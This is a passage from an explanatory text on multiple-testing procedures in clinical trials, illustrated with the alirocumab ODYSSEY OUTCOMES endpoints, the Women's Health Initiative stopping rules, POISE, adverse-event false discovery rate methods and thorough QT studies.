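The researcher considers every set of the null hypotheses, from single ones up to all m together. For each set, the researcher tests the joint hypothesis that every member is true, using a test that would falsely reject it with probability at most alpha. The researcher may reject an individual null hypothesis only after rejecting every joint hypothesis that includes it. Seven endpoints form 127 sets, and each endpoint belongs to 64 of them.

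This controls the family-wise error rate. Let T be the set of all true null hypotheses. The researcher can reject a member of T only by also rejecting the joint hypothesis that every member of T is true. That joint hypothesis is true, so the chance of rejecting it is at most alpha. The chance of one or more false rejections is therefore also at most alpha, whichever hypotheses T contains.

The researcher gets Holm's procedure by testing every set of hypotheses with Bonferroni, which rejects a set of k hypotheses when its smallest p-value is at most α/k.

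1. The hypothesis with the smallest p-value belongs to the full set of m, whose threshold is α/m. If it passes there, it passes in all its other sets too, because smaller sets have higher thresholds. One comparison with α/m is enough.
2. For the hypothesis with the second-smallest p-value, the researcher has already rejected every set that also includes the first. The remaining sets have at most m − 1 members, and the second p-value is the smallest in each of them, so one comparison with α/(m − 1) is enough.
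3. The same reasoning gives α/(m − 2) for the third, and so on up to α for the last.
4. If a comparison fails, the researcher cannot reject the set made up of all the remaining hypotheses. Each of them belongs to that set, so none of them can be rejected individually, and the procedure has to stop.

In the alirocumab data, death from any cause fails in only three of its 64 sets. It passes on its own and in the 60 sets that include at least one of the four successful endpoints. It fails when paired with coronary death or with cardiovascular death, where the threshold is 0.025, and in the set of all three death endpoints, where the threshold is 0.0167.

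Bonferroni's test does not use the correlation among the three death endpoints, which is high because every coronary death is also a cardiovascular death and every cardiovascular death is also a death from any cause. A test that used it would have higher thresholds. A rough calculation from the numbers of shared deaths gives a joint p-value of about 0.05 for the three endpoints, but the figures are too rounded to show which side of the limit it falls on. The FDA's appendix includes resampling methods, which use a trial's own data to allow for correlation. They can have more power than the other procedures, but they usually need large trials and depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

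Hochberg's procedure is a simplified form of closed testing that uses a different joint test, Simes's test. Simes's test rejects the claim that all k hypotheses in a set are true if, for any i from 1 to k, the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × α/k. Hochberg's procedure requires the assumption about correlation because Simes's test does.

### The same p-values in another order

The trial used *fixed-sequence testing*, in which each hypothesis is tested only if all the earlier ones were rejected. Any false rejection therefore requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the order, and the chance of that is at most alpha. So every test can use the full alpha, whatever the correlation between the endpoints.

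The drawback is that once one endpoint fails, no later endpoint can count as statistically significant. In an example from the FDA, the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has one of 0.001. The second result does not count as significant, although it would have under Bonferroni's correction.

Death from any cause would have succeeded at 0.05 if the alirocumab investigators had put it fifth, immediately after the composite of death, heart attack and stroke, or anywhere earlier. It only had to come before both coronary death and cardiovascular death, as it does in a third of the 5,040 possible orders.

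The planned order had a medical rationale. A cholesterol drug should have its most direct effect on coronary deaths, and deaths from unrelated causes such as cancer would dilute that effect. If alirocumab cut cardiovascular deaths by 15% and had no effect on other deaths, a trial with this many deaths would have about 45% power to detect a difference in cardiovascular death and 32% for death from any cause. That favours testing cardiovascular death first. If the drug instead cut deaths from all causes by 15%, the power for death from any cause would rise to about 59%.

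Coronary death was a poor choice to test first of the three endpoints under either assumption, because the trial had only about a 39% chance of detecting a 15% reduction. A drug that achieved this reduction was therefore more likely than not to fail the first test, leaving the other two endpoints untested.

The *Amended Clinical Trial Protocol No. 11* (February 2016) lists the secondary objectives differently. Death from any cause comes straight after the composite of death, heart attack and stroke, without coronary or cardiovascular death between them. This is a list of comparisons rather than a testing order, so it doesn't show that anyone moved deaths down the sequence. But if the investigators had tested the endpoints in that order, the result on deaths would have counted as statistically significant.

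### Gates between families of endpoints

*Gatekeeping* applies the same idea to groups of endpoints, called families. Researchers can test a later family only if an earlier one has met a stated condition. In ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, the first family was the single primary endpoint, and the second was the ordered list of seven secondary endpoints.

In *serial gatekeeping*, every endpoint in the first family must succeed before the second family can be tested. Each endpoint in the first family can use the full alpha, as co-primary endpoints do, and the second family then receives the full alpha too. In *parallel gatekeeping*, the second family can be tested after one success in the first, but it receives only the alpha assigned to the successful endpoints.

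Suppose the investigators had put "any coronary event" and coronary death in one family and made death from any cause the first endpoint tested in the next. With a serial gate, the failure on coronary death would have ended the testing. With a parallel gate and Bonferroni's correction, each endpoint in the first family would have been tested at 0.025. "Any coronary event" would have succeeded and passed its 0.025 to the second family, while coronary death's 0.025 would have been lost. Death from any cause would then have missed its 0.025 threshold by 0.001.

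Researchers can't use the ordinary Holm procedure for the first family in a parallel design. After a success, Holm's procedure transfers the alpha to the other endpoints in the same family, so passing it to the next family as well would use it twice. Bonferroni's correction avoids this, as does a truncated Holm procedure, which transfers only part of the alpha within the family. The FDA notes that a sponsor may sometimes prefer Bonferroni's correction for its primary endpoints, despite the lower power, because it leaves more alpha for the secondary ones.

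Neither kind of gate by itself requires an assumption about correlation, but using Hochberg's procedure within a family does.

### A weighted graph

Bretz, Maurer and colleagues proposed a graphical method in 2009 that includes many of these procedures as special cases. Each endpoint is a node, and the total alpha is divided among the nodes at the start. Arrows between nodes have weights from 0 to 1, and the weights on the arrows leaving any node sum to at most 1. When an endpoint succeeds, the researcher removes its node and sends its alpha along the arrows in proportion to their weights.

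The researcher must also reconnect the arrows that ran through the removed node. If g(j,k) is the weight of the arrow from j to k, then after the removal of node i the new weight is

[g(j,k) + g(j,i) × g(i,k)] / [1 − g(j,i) × g(i,j)]

The numerator adds the route that used to run through i, and the denominator removes the route from j to i and back. Testing continues until no remaining endpoint passes at its current level. Every step is a Bonferroni test, so the basic method needs no assumption about correlation.

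In a graph for fixed-sequence testing, the first endpoint starts with all the alpha, and each endpoint has an arrow of weight 1 to the next. For Holm's procedure with two endpoints, each starts with an alpha of 0.025 and has an arrow of weight 1 to the other.

The alirocumab investigators could have used a graph to reserve some alpha for deaths. For example, suppose "any coronary event" starts with 0.04 and death from any cause with 0.01. Arrows of weight 1 connect the first four endpoints in the trial's order. The fourth endpoint has two arrows of weight ½, one to death from any cause and one to coronary death. Three more arrows, each of weight 1, form a loop from death from any cause to coronary death, then to cardiovascular death, and back.

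1. "Any coronary event" succeeds at 0.04, with a p-value of 0.001, and passes its alpha to the next endpoint.
2. Major coronary event (0.006), any cardiovascular event (0.0003) and the composite of death, heart attack and stroke (0.0003) succeed in turn at the same level.
3. The 0.04 divides. Coronary death receives 0.02, and death from any cause receives the other 0.02, which brings its total to 0.03.
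4. Death from any cause succeeds, since 0.026 is below 0.03. It passes its 0.03 to coronary death, which now has the full 0.05.
5. Coronary death fails, with a p-value of 0.38. Cardiovascular death has no alpha, so testing ends.

The weights decide the outcome, just as the order does in a sequence. Death from any cause succeeds as an endpoint only if it receives at least 40% of the 0.04 that the fourth endpoint passes on. With only a quarter, its level would be 0.02 and it would fail. Anyone who draws the graph after seeing the results, as in this example, can choose weights that make the endpoint succeed, so the success in step 4 is not evidence that alirocumab prevents deaths.

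A practical advantage of a graph like this is that deaths get a formal test even if all the event endpoints fail. Reserving 0.01 for that test lowers the level for the other endpoints only from 0.05 to 0.04.

| Procedure | Level for death from any cause (p = 0.026) | Accepted? | Assumption about correlation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0071 | No | No |
| Holm | 0.0167 | No | No |
| Hochberg | 0.0167 | No | Yes |
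| Fixed sequence, trial's order | Not tested | No | No |
| Fixed sequence, death from any cause fifth | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| Parallel gate in the example above | 0.025 | No | No |
| Weighted graph in the example above | 0.03 | Yes | No |

All the procedures in the table except the parallel gate, which involves only some of the endpoints, also accept the first four secondary endpoints.

### What the labels say about deaths

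The FDA first approved alirocumab for cardiovascular use to reduce the risk of heart attack, stroke and unstable angina requiring hospital admission in adults with established cardiovascular disease, according to an earlier label from Regeneron. The approved use did not mention death. *Effect of statin add-on therapy on cardiovascular mortality*, a review of cholesterol drugs, reports that the approval was based on ODYSSEY OUTCOMES.

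The current label, the FDA's *PRALUENT (alirocumab) injection, for subcutaneous use* (2025), is broader. It covers adults at increased risk and lists coronary death among the major cardiovascular events that the drug reduces. This accurately describes the composite endpoint, but a doctor could easily conclude that the drug prevents coronary deaths, even though the testing sequence failed at that endpoint.

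The label's table of results gives the number of deaths from any cause in each group and a hazard ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.98). The heading above them labels the result as not statistically significant under the planned method for controlling Type I error. The label omits the p-value, but readers can infer that the nominal value was probably below 0.05 because the interval excludes 1.

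European regulators similarly approved alirocumab to reduce cardiovascular risk by lowering LDL cholesterol, and the product information describes the reduction in deaths as only nominally significant. Sanofi uses the same qualification on its page for British prescribers, where it describes the drug as "associated with" lower mortality.

The companies could still benefit from the figure without making a formal claim. Citeline's *Can Sanofi Catch Up With Amgen Now That Praluent Has CV Risk-Reduction*, a trade-press article, suggested that the mortality data on the American label might give Praluent an edge over its better-selling rival, Repatha.

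Medical papers have not always kept this qualification. *PCSK9 Inhibition*, a review of the drug class, explains that the result is only nominally significant because earlier endpoints failed. But *Management of Dyslipidemia in Type 2 Diabetes* describes deaths as "significantly lower" on alirocumab, and the abstract of *Safety of the PCSK9 inhibitor alirocumab* states that the trial demonstrated lower all-cause death. In Steg, Szarek and colleagues, the investigators wrote more carefully that the drug "has the potential to reduce death".

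That caution is justified, because 27 of the 58 fewer deaths on alirocumab were from causes other than cardiovascular disease (94 on the drug, 121 on placebo), and there is no obvious reason why lowering cholesterol should prevent those. Doctors may have misclassified some causes of death, and a heart attack can leave a patient less able to survive another illness, but chance is a plausible explanation for much of the difference. FOURIER, a larger trial of the similar drug evolocumab, did not find fewer deaths, although it followed patients for a shorter time.

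Steg and colleagues also emphasised that deaths were 29% lower on alirocumab among patients whose LDL cholesterol was at least 100 mg/dL when they joined the trial. The analysis was post hoc, meaning the investigators had not planned it, and the pattern across LDL groups was uneven. The hazard ratio for death was 0.89 for patients below 80 mg/dL, 1.03 for those between 80 and 100, and 0.71 for those at 100 or above.

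In the March 2018 slides, the p-value for whether the effect on deaths differed between these groups was 0.12. Steg and colleagues later reported 0.007. The p-value may have changed because the later test compared absolute reductions in risk, which tend to be larger in patients who start at higher risk. Either test may be legitimate, but choosing between them after seeing the results is another source of multiplicity.

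### The objection to an order chosen by the sponsor

It seems strange that the evidence about deaths should depend on their place in a list of endpoints. Two companies could run identical trials and get identical results, yet have their findings on deaths labelled differently because one had listed death from any cause fifth and the other seventh. Rothman made a similar complaint about corrections for multiple testing.

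An order chosen after seeing the results would not control the risk of false claims, because the sponsor could always put the smallest p-value first. For a useless drug with seven independent endpoints, each tested for benefit at 2.5%, the chance of at least one false claim would be 16%, the same as with no correction. Fixing the order in advance keeps that chance at 2.5%, even if the order is a bad one. A bad order does reduce the trial's power, and it can leave doctors without a claim that is true.

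This reply justifies fixing the order in advance, but it does not change the strength of the p-value of 0.026 as evidence about deaths. A doctor who wants to know whether alirocumab saves lives should consider the size of the effect, the causes of death and the results for similar drugs. A regulator, however, needs a rule for granting claims that works across many drugs, including those whose sponsors have selected their best results.

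The FDA lets sponsors rank endpoints by clinical importance or by likelihood of success. These rankings often conflict because deaths are rarer than heart attacks, and a sponsor that wants as many claims as possible will put the more common events first. In ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, the first three authors, all academics, conceived the protocol and analysis plan and developed them with the rest of the steering committee and the companies. Regulators approved both documents, so the order was not the sponsor's choice alone.

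The objection is more persuasive as a criticism of putting all the alpha into a single sequence. The FDA acknowledges that it is often impossible to know the best order beforehand. A graph that reserves some alpha for deaths reduces the damage from guessing the order wrong, although someone still has to choose the weights.

### Where the guidance stands

The FDA's guidance, final since October 2022, is nonbinding and in most cases does not favour one method over another. Sponsors should choose the most powerful method that suits the trial and controls the Type I error rate. If they plan to use a different statistical framework, such as a Bayesian one, they should discuss it with the agency early. The same multiplicity considerations apply to safety outcomes that a sponsor formally tests, but the guidance does not cover safety analyses outside the planned set of tests.

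The EMA's *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* covers the same problem in applications to market a medicine in Europe. The agency published a draft revision in 2017 but does not appear to have finalized it, so the 2002 document remains its settled position. That document already accepted fixed-sequence testing at the full alpha. It also ruled out confirmatory claims for the first endpoint to fail and every endpoint ranked below it. In the alirocumab trial, those endpoints were coronary death, cardiovascular death and death from any cause.

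## The Women's Health Initiative: stopping a trial on one harm and an overall index

The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a US government research programme on the health of older women, needed a rule for judging harms as well as one for claiming benefits, because it was testing hormones that millions of women already took. One of its trials compared a daily pill of oestrogen plus progestin with a placebo in 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. Earlier observational studies had suggested that hormones cut coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, so heart disease was the primary endpoint. The primary adverse outcome was invasive breast cancer, the harm that investigators most expected.

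The trial was due to run until 2005, but on 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, an independent monitoring board recommended stopping it (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002, *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women*). The pill had not prevented heart disease, and the breast cancer results had crossed a limit that the board had agreed years before.

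### How the board wrote its rule

The trial's statisticians explain how they built the plan in Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*. They made up sets of results that the trial might show with two-thirds of the data in, some better than expected and some worse. For each set, board members said whether they would stop the trial, would continue it or could not decide. Their answers depended mainly on heart disease and breast cancer, and the statisticians chose boundaries to match those answers. The board formally approved the plan in early 1998, after the first interim analysis, though the plan had been nearly final for a year.

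The plan covered eight outcomes: heart disease, stroke, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), breast, colorectal and endometrial cancer, hip fracture, and death from other causes. Every six months, the statisticians calculated a z-score for each outcome by dividing the difference between the groups by its standard error. A negative score here means that the hormone group had more events. They also calculated a z-score for a *global index*, which counted each woman once, when she had her first of the eight outcomes.

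The board would consider stopping in either of two situations:

- for benefit, if heart disease crossed its upper boundary and the index crossed an upper boundary of its own;
- for harm, if any one of the eight outcomes crossed its lower boundary and the index was below −1.

The one-sided alpha was 2.5% for a benefit on heart disease and 5% for a harm on breast cancer. A Bonferroni correction divided another 5% equally among the other seven harms. A harmless pill therefore had at most a 10% chance of crossing any harm boundary, before the board considered the index. Only heart disease had a boundary for benefit. Hormones were already expected to prevent fractures, for example, so the board thought that confirming this would not change medical practice.

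The plan used *O'Brien-Fleming boundaries* to allow for repeated looks at the data. At the k-th of K planned analyses, the boundary is C × √(K/k), with C chosen so that the chance of a false crossing over the whole trial equals alpha. The WHI planned 15 interim analyses and a final one. For breast cancer, the boundary is about −7.3 at the first analysis, −2.32 at the tenth and −1.83 at the last. Only a very large difference could stop the trial near the start, but the final boundary is only slightly stricter than the −1.645 needed for a single test at 5%.

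### Why harm had an easier boundary

Anderson and colleagues justify the higher alpha for harm by the need to protect volunteers, especially in a prevention trial, whose healthy participants have less to gain from treatment than patients do. The higher alpha also makes a false alarm more likely.

At the tenth analysis, the heart disease score had to reach 2.68 to count as a benefit, while the breast cancer score had to reach only −2.32 to count as a harm. If the pill's effect were large enough to produce an average score of 2.8 for benefit or −2.8 for harm by then, the score would cross the benefit boundary 55% of the time and the breast cancer boundary 68% of the time.

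For the other seven harms, Bonferroni's correction more than cancelled this advantage. An effect of the same size would cross their boundary of −3.25 only 33% of the time. One of the seven was heart disease, so the board needed stronger evidence to conclude that hormones caused heart disease than to conclude that they prevented it. European regulators had this problem in mind when they called such corrections counterproductive for safety data.

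The index did more to favour caution. An upper boundary of 2.32 made it hard to stop for benefit, while −1 was a weak condition for harm. Breast cancers made up about a fifth of the events in the index, which weakened that condition further. A rough calculation suggests that if the pill had no effect, about 60% of chance crossings of the breast cancer boundary at the tenth analysis would also have pushed the index below −1.

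### The tenth analysis

The first sign of harm was in the heart. By early 2000, the index had crossed its lower boundary, but no single disease had crossed its own, so the trial continued. The board had the investigators tell participants in 2000 and 2001 that heart attacks, strokes and blood clots had increased. *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007) reports that the board spent several years deliberating over this unexpected effect.

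In April 2002, the trial's statisticians saw that the breast cancer result had crossed its stopping boundary. The figures below are from the tenth analysis, which used data to the end of February. A hazard ratio above 1 means a higher rate of events among women taking hormones.

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Hazard ratio | z | Boundary for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
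| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | 1.28 | −3.19 | −2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | 1.29 | −1.23 | −3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | 1.41 | −2.33 | −3.25 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 66 | 31 | 1.99 | −2.17 | −3.25 |
| Colorectal cancer | 41 | 63 | 0.61 | 2.73 | −3.25 |
| Endometrial cancer | 22 | 24 | 0.86 | 1.00 | −3.25 |
| Hip fracture | 42 | 61 | 0.64 | 1.89 | −3.25 |
| Death from other causes | 152 | 153 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −3.25 |
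| Global index | 713 | 592 | 1.14 | −1.62 | −1.00 |

Both conditions for harm held, but the result depended heavily on which disease the investigators had named as the primary adverse outcome. If breast cancer had been one of the seven other harms, its score of −3.19 would have fallen just short of the −3.25 boundary. If stroke had been the primary adverse outcome instead, its score of −2.33 would have just crossed the −2.32 boundary. The investigators had made this choice years earlier, and it determined how the same data would be judged, as the order of endpoints did in the alirocumab trial.

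The choice of test mattered as much, because without the planned weights the score would have been −2.05, which does not cross the boundary. The planned scores gave less weight to early events because the designers thought that hormones would act slowly and that early differences would mostly be due to chance. For cancer, the weight rose steadily from zero at enrolment to its full value after ten years. Breast cancers followed the expected pattern, with 11 in the hormone group and 17 in the placebo group in the first year, but 34 and 12 in the fifth.

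The assumption was wrong for heart disease. The excess appeared in the first year, when the weighted test could barely detect it. After another trial reported a similar early excess in 1998, the board asked for unweighted scores as well. It rejected other changes, such as redefining the monitored outcomes, because the reasons for them came mostly from the trial's own data, and acting on that data would have raised the error rate.

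The statisticians ran an extra analysis before the May meeting, with two more months of data. The breast cancer score weakened to −2.92 but stayed beyond the boundary. Anderson and colleagues describe this as added assurance that the finding wasn't due to chance, but it can't have added much because the two analyses shared nearly all their data.

The board weighed the harms against the benefits after the crossing, rather than stopping the trial automatically. It judged that the added breast cancers, together with some increase in heart disease, stroke and lung clots, outweighed fewer fractures and possibly fewer colorectal cancers. The absolute differences were small. For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more lung clots and 7 more cases of heart disease, and 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures.

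### Two sets of confidence intervals

The published paper used data through the end of April and gave two 95% confidence intervals for each outcome, one nominal and one adjusted for multiple testing.

| Outcome | Hazard ratio | Nominal interval | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.26 | 1.00–1.59 | 0.83–1.92 |
| Heart disease | 1.29 | 1.02–1.63 | 0.85–1.97 |
| Stroke | 1.41 | 1.07–1.85 | 0.86–2.31 |
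| Pulmonary embolism | 2.13 | 1.39–3.25 | 0.99–4.56 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 | 0.43–0.92 | 0.32–1.24 |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 | 0.45–0.98 | 0.33–1.33 |
| Global index | 1.15 | 1.03–1.28 | 0.95–1.39 |

Every adjusted interval includes 1, the value that represents no effect. Critics could therefore say the board stopped a trial of 16,608 women over a cancer risk that the investigators' own adjusted figures did not establish.

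Much of the gap comes from a change in method. The board had used the weighted test at a one-sided 5% level. The paper used an unweighted analysis, which is easier to interpret, and two-sided 95% intervals, which leave 2.5% on each side. It mentioned the weighted score only when describing how the trial ended. Anderson and colleagues later conceded that showing the planned analysis alongside the other results might have prevented the doubts, and that two sets of intervals had made the paper harder to interpret.

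The adjusted intervals may also be wider than the authors intended. According to the paper, Bonferroni's correction did not apply to breast cancer, heart disease or the index. Yet on a logarithmic scale, all the adjusted intervals, including those three, are about 1.8 times as wide as the nominal ones. Correcting the breast cancer interval for repeated looks alone should widen it by a factor of about 1.4, to roughly 0.92 to 1.73. That interval still includes 1, so the critics' point still holds, but the evidence looks less weak.

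Anderson and colleagues suggest reading the two intervals as limits between which the right answer probably lies. For heart disease they favour the nominal interval, because the adjustment assumes that the board stopped the trial when heart disease crossed its boundary, and heart disease had not crossed it. This is a reasonable argument about repeated looks, but it does not address the number of outcomes. For breast cancer, the planned test, with a p-value of about 0.0007, deserves the most weight because the investigators chose it before they had any results.

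### Later follow-up and the warning labels

Longer follow-up supported the finding on breast cancer. *Estrogen plus progestin and breast cancer incidence and mortality in postmenopausal women*, a 2010 paper in *JAMA*, reported a hazard ratio of 1.25 after an average of 11 years, with 25 deaths from breast cancer in the hormone group and 12 in the placebo group. Chlebowski, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Menopausal Hormone Therapy With Breast Cancer Incidence and Mortality*, put the hazard ratio at 1.28 (1.13 to 1.45) after about twenty years. The estimate did not shrink as carvedilol's did, but the later figures include the original cases, so they are not an independent test.

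The finding on deaths became less clear. By 2020 the hazard ratio for death from breast cancer was 1.35, with a confidence interval of 0.94 to 1.95. That interval is compatible with anything from a slight reduction in deaths to almost twice as many, but Cancer World reported the result as "no effect on mortality".

The FDA added boxed warnings, its most prominent kind, to menopausal hormones in 2003. In November 2025, HHS, the US health department, announced that the FDA would remove most of them, and described the WHI's increase in breast cancer as "statistically non-significant". That description is consistent with the published confidence interval, which just touches 1, but it does not account for the planned test or the later follow-up.

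The better argument for new labels is about age. Only a third of the women in the trial were in their fifties, when most women seek treatment for hot flushes. FDA officials cited studies that found few risks when women start hormones before 60 or within ten years of menopause, according to Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*. JoAnn Manson, a WHI investigator, told OPB for *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) that the boxed warning "scares everyone away" and that removing it might draw attention to how the findings differ by age. Other experts objected that the FDA had not publicly consulted its independent advisers about the change.

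On 12 February, the FDA (2026) approved the first six revised labels, which no longer carry boxed warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or probable dementia. The agency did not ask companies to remove cardiovascular disease or breast cancer from the ordinary warnings, and it kept the boxed warning about endometrial cancer on oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body, as Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) explains. Three more oestrogen patches received new labels on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

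### What an index can hide

The WHI ran a parallel trial of oestrogen alone, under nearly the same plan, in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. At its thirteenth analysis in late 2003, the score for stroke was −2.54, close to its boundary of −2.79. But 623 women in each group had had an event counted in the index, because fewer hip fractures and, unexpectedly, fewer breast cancers in the oestrogen group had offset its additional strokes. The index score was −0.22, so the trial would not have met the plan's criteria for stopping even if stroke had crossed its boundary.

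The board could not agree on what to do. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which sponsored the trials, asked a separate committee to review the results. The institute then stopped the trial in February 2004, citing the lack of any heart benefit and one harm, stroke, which had met neither condition of the written rule.

Whether that was right depends on how many fractures or breast cancers must be prevented to make up for one stroke. The index counts them equally, which is itself a choice of weights. Its designers had considered weighting each disease by its burden, but they could not settle on the weights. They also rejected using total deaths, since the trial was unlikely to detect an effect on them. Green and Freedman, in *Early stopping of prevention trials when multiple outcomes are of interest*, mention another option, comparing expected mortality, which would give more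 weight to diseases that kill more often.

In the POISE trial, a composite endpoint improved while a more serious component got worse, as the FDA warns can happen. The trial tested metoprolol, another beta-blocker, in 8,351 patients having surgery other than heart surgery. The POISE Study Group reported the results in 2008 in *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery*. The primary endpoint combined cardiovascular death, nonfatal heart attack and nonfatal cardiac arrest.

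| Outcome | Metoprolol | Placebo | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 244 (5.8%) | 290 (6.9%) | 0.04 |
| Heart attack | 176 (4.2%) | 239 (5.7%) | 0.002 |
| Cardiovascular death | 75 (1.8%) | 58 (1.4%) | 0.14 |
| Death from any cause | 129 (3.1%) | 97 (2.3%) | 0.03 |
| Stroke | 41 (1.0%) | 19 (0.5%) | 0.005 |

Metoprolol met its composite primary endpoint because it prevented heart attacks. But 32 more patients died on metoprolol than on placebo, and twice as many had strokes, which the composite did not include.

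If a board had applied the WHI's two conditions to POISE with this composite as the index, it could not have stopped the trial for harm, because the index would have favoured the drug even if deaths had crossed their boundary. Requiring support from an index prevents a board from stopping a useful treatment because of a minor harm, but it also lets common, milder benefits outweigh a rare and grave harm. A plan could avoid this by exempting death, and perhaps stroke, from the index requirement. That would cause some extra false alarms, which a strict boundary for those outcomes could limit.

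### Hundreds of kinds of adverse event

The WHI's statisticians could give each harm its own boundary because there were only eight harms to monitor. In an ordinary drug trial, doctors record every adverse event, from headache to kidney failure, and the final tables may list hundreds of kinds, grouped by body system. With 300 independent comparisons at a one-sided 2.5% level, a harmless drug would appear to cause 7.5 harms on average. Bonferroni's correction would lower the threshold for each comparison to about 0.008%, and the trial would then miss most real harms.

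The FDA's guidance does not cover such tables. Devan Mehrotra and Joseph Heyse (2004) proposed a method for these tables in *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data*. They called it the *double false discovery rate*, a name coined by the statistician John Tukey, and illustrated it with three vaccine trials. The method uses the body systems and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure twice:

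1. Take the smallest p-value in each body system to represent it, and apply the procedure to these representatives.
2. Within each system, apply the procedure to all its event types.
3. Flag an event type only if both its system and the event type itself pass.

Suppose a trial records 40 event types, five in each of eight body systems. The p-values for the digestive system are 0.002, 0.01, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.70. The smallest p-value for the skin is 0.02, for a rash, and the smallest p-values for the other six systems range from 0.05 to 0.38. With both stages set at 5%, the digestive system passes the first stage because 0.002 is below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. The skin fails because 0.02 is above the second threshold of 0.0125. Within the digestive system, the three smallest p-values pass their thresholds of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, so the method flags three event types.

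Bonferroni's correction would flag none of the 40, and neither would a single Benjamini-Hochberg procedure across all of them. With no correction, five would have p-values of 0.05 or less. The double procedure flags a digestive complaint with a p-value of 0.02 but does not flag the rash with the same value. This makes sense if drugs tend to cause related problems together, since a rise in nausea is more credible when vomiting and diarrhoea have also increased. However, the procedure is more likely to miss a harm that occurs in isolation, and its results can change if an event is assigned to a different body system.

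Running both stages at 5% does not guarantee an overall false discovery rate of 5%, so Mehrotra and Heyse used resampling to choose the levels. The first stage also favours large body systems, which have more chances of a small p-value. Mehrotra and Adewale addressed this in a 2012 revision by correcting the p-values within each system before choosing one to represent it.

No version of the method is much help in detecting rare harms. If three of 1,000 patients on a drug suffer liver failure and none of 1,000 on placebo do, the one-sided p-value is about 0.125, which is not significant even without a correction. Companies therefore often sort adverse events into three tiers. They test a few suspected harms formally, as the WHI did, screen the common events with a method like this one, and have doctors review the rare ones case by case.

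## Heart-rhythm and gene-damage tests: rules under which every test must come out clean

A reviewer who screens hundreds of kinds of adverse event has to accept some false alarms. For a few grave dangers, including heart-rhythm disturbances from drugs and gene damage from chemicals, regulators have been stricter and cleared a product only if every test in a set came out clean. Under such an *any-signal rule*, one alarming result is enough to trigger action. Statisticians can prove a limit on missed dangers for the heart-rhythm tests but not for the gene-damage tests, which most harmless chemicals fail.

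### The thorough QT study

Some drugs for conditions unrelated to the heart, such as the hay-fever drug terfenadine, delay the electrical recovery of the heart muscle after each beat. This lengthens the QT interval on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The interval runs from the start of electrical activity in the heart's main pumping chambers to the end of their recovery, and typically lasts about 400 milliseconds. A long interval raises the risk of torsade de pointes, a rare rhythm disturbance that can cause sudden death. Ordinary trials are too small to reliably produce even one case, so regulators use the QT interval to assess the risk.

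The standard heart-rhythm test, the *thorough QT study*, comes from ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a guideline usually known as E14. ICH is the body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. In the study, healthy volunteers take the drug, a placebo and a positive control, which is a drug known to lengthen the QT interval slightly. Investigators record ECGs at set times after the dose, correct the QT interval for heart rate (giving QTc) and compare the drug with the placebo at each time.

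Drugs that lengthen the QT interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade. ICH calls a study negative if the upper 95% confidence bound for the drug's largest mean effect at any time point is below 10 milliseconds. The margin between 5 and 10 allows for sampling error.

A trial of the cancer drug linifanib tested 24 patients at ten time points after a dose taken fasting and ten after a dose taken with food. *Results of a phase I, open-label, randomized, crossover study evaluating the effects* reports estimated changes in the heart's electrical recovery time from −6.0 to +0.6 milliseconds. The highest of the twenty upper bounds was 4.3 milliseconds, so linifanib met the criterion. The trial's conclusion that the drug had "no effect" on electrical recovery is too strong, because the test can only exclude an effect above a certain size.

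Testing each time point separately catches a brief peak. If a drug lengthened the interval by 12 milliseconds three hours after the dose and by 2 milliseconds at each of nine other time points, the average would be 3 milliseconds, and the drug could pass a rule based on the average.

### Why every test can keep its full alpha

In the report of a 2012 trial, *Midostaurin does not prolong cardiac repolarization defined in a thorough electrocardiogram trial*, the null hypothesis is that midostaurin lengthens the interval by 10 milliseconds or more at one or more of nine time points. The alternative is that the effect is below 10 milliseconds at all nine. This is called an intersection-union test because, in set notation, the alternative is an intersection and the null hypothesis is a union.

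At a single time point, an upper 95% bound below 10 milliseconds is equivalent to rejecting the hypothesis of "10 or more" at a one-sided alpha of 5%. In 1982 the statistician Roger Berger showed why that alpha does not have to be divided among the time points. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* dealt with buyers who accept a batch of goods only if it meets several standards at once. His argument has four steps when applied to heart-rhythm tests.

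1. Suppose the null hypothesis is true. Then there is at least one time, h, at which the drug's real effect is 10 milliseconds or more.
2. To clear the drug, the investigators have to reject the null hypothesis for every time point, including h.
3. The null hypothesis for h is true, so the chance of rejecting it is at most alpha.
4. The chance of passing every test cannot exceed the chance of passing one of them, so the chance of clearing the drug is also at most alpha.

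In symbols, P(pass every test) ≤ P(pass the test at h) ≤ α. Neither the number of tests nor their correlation enters the argument.

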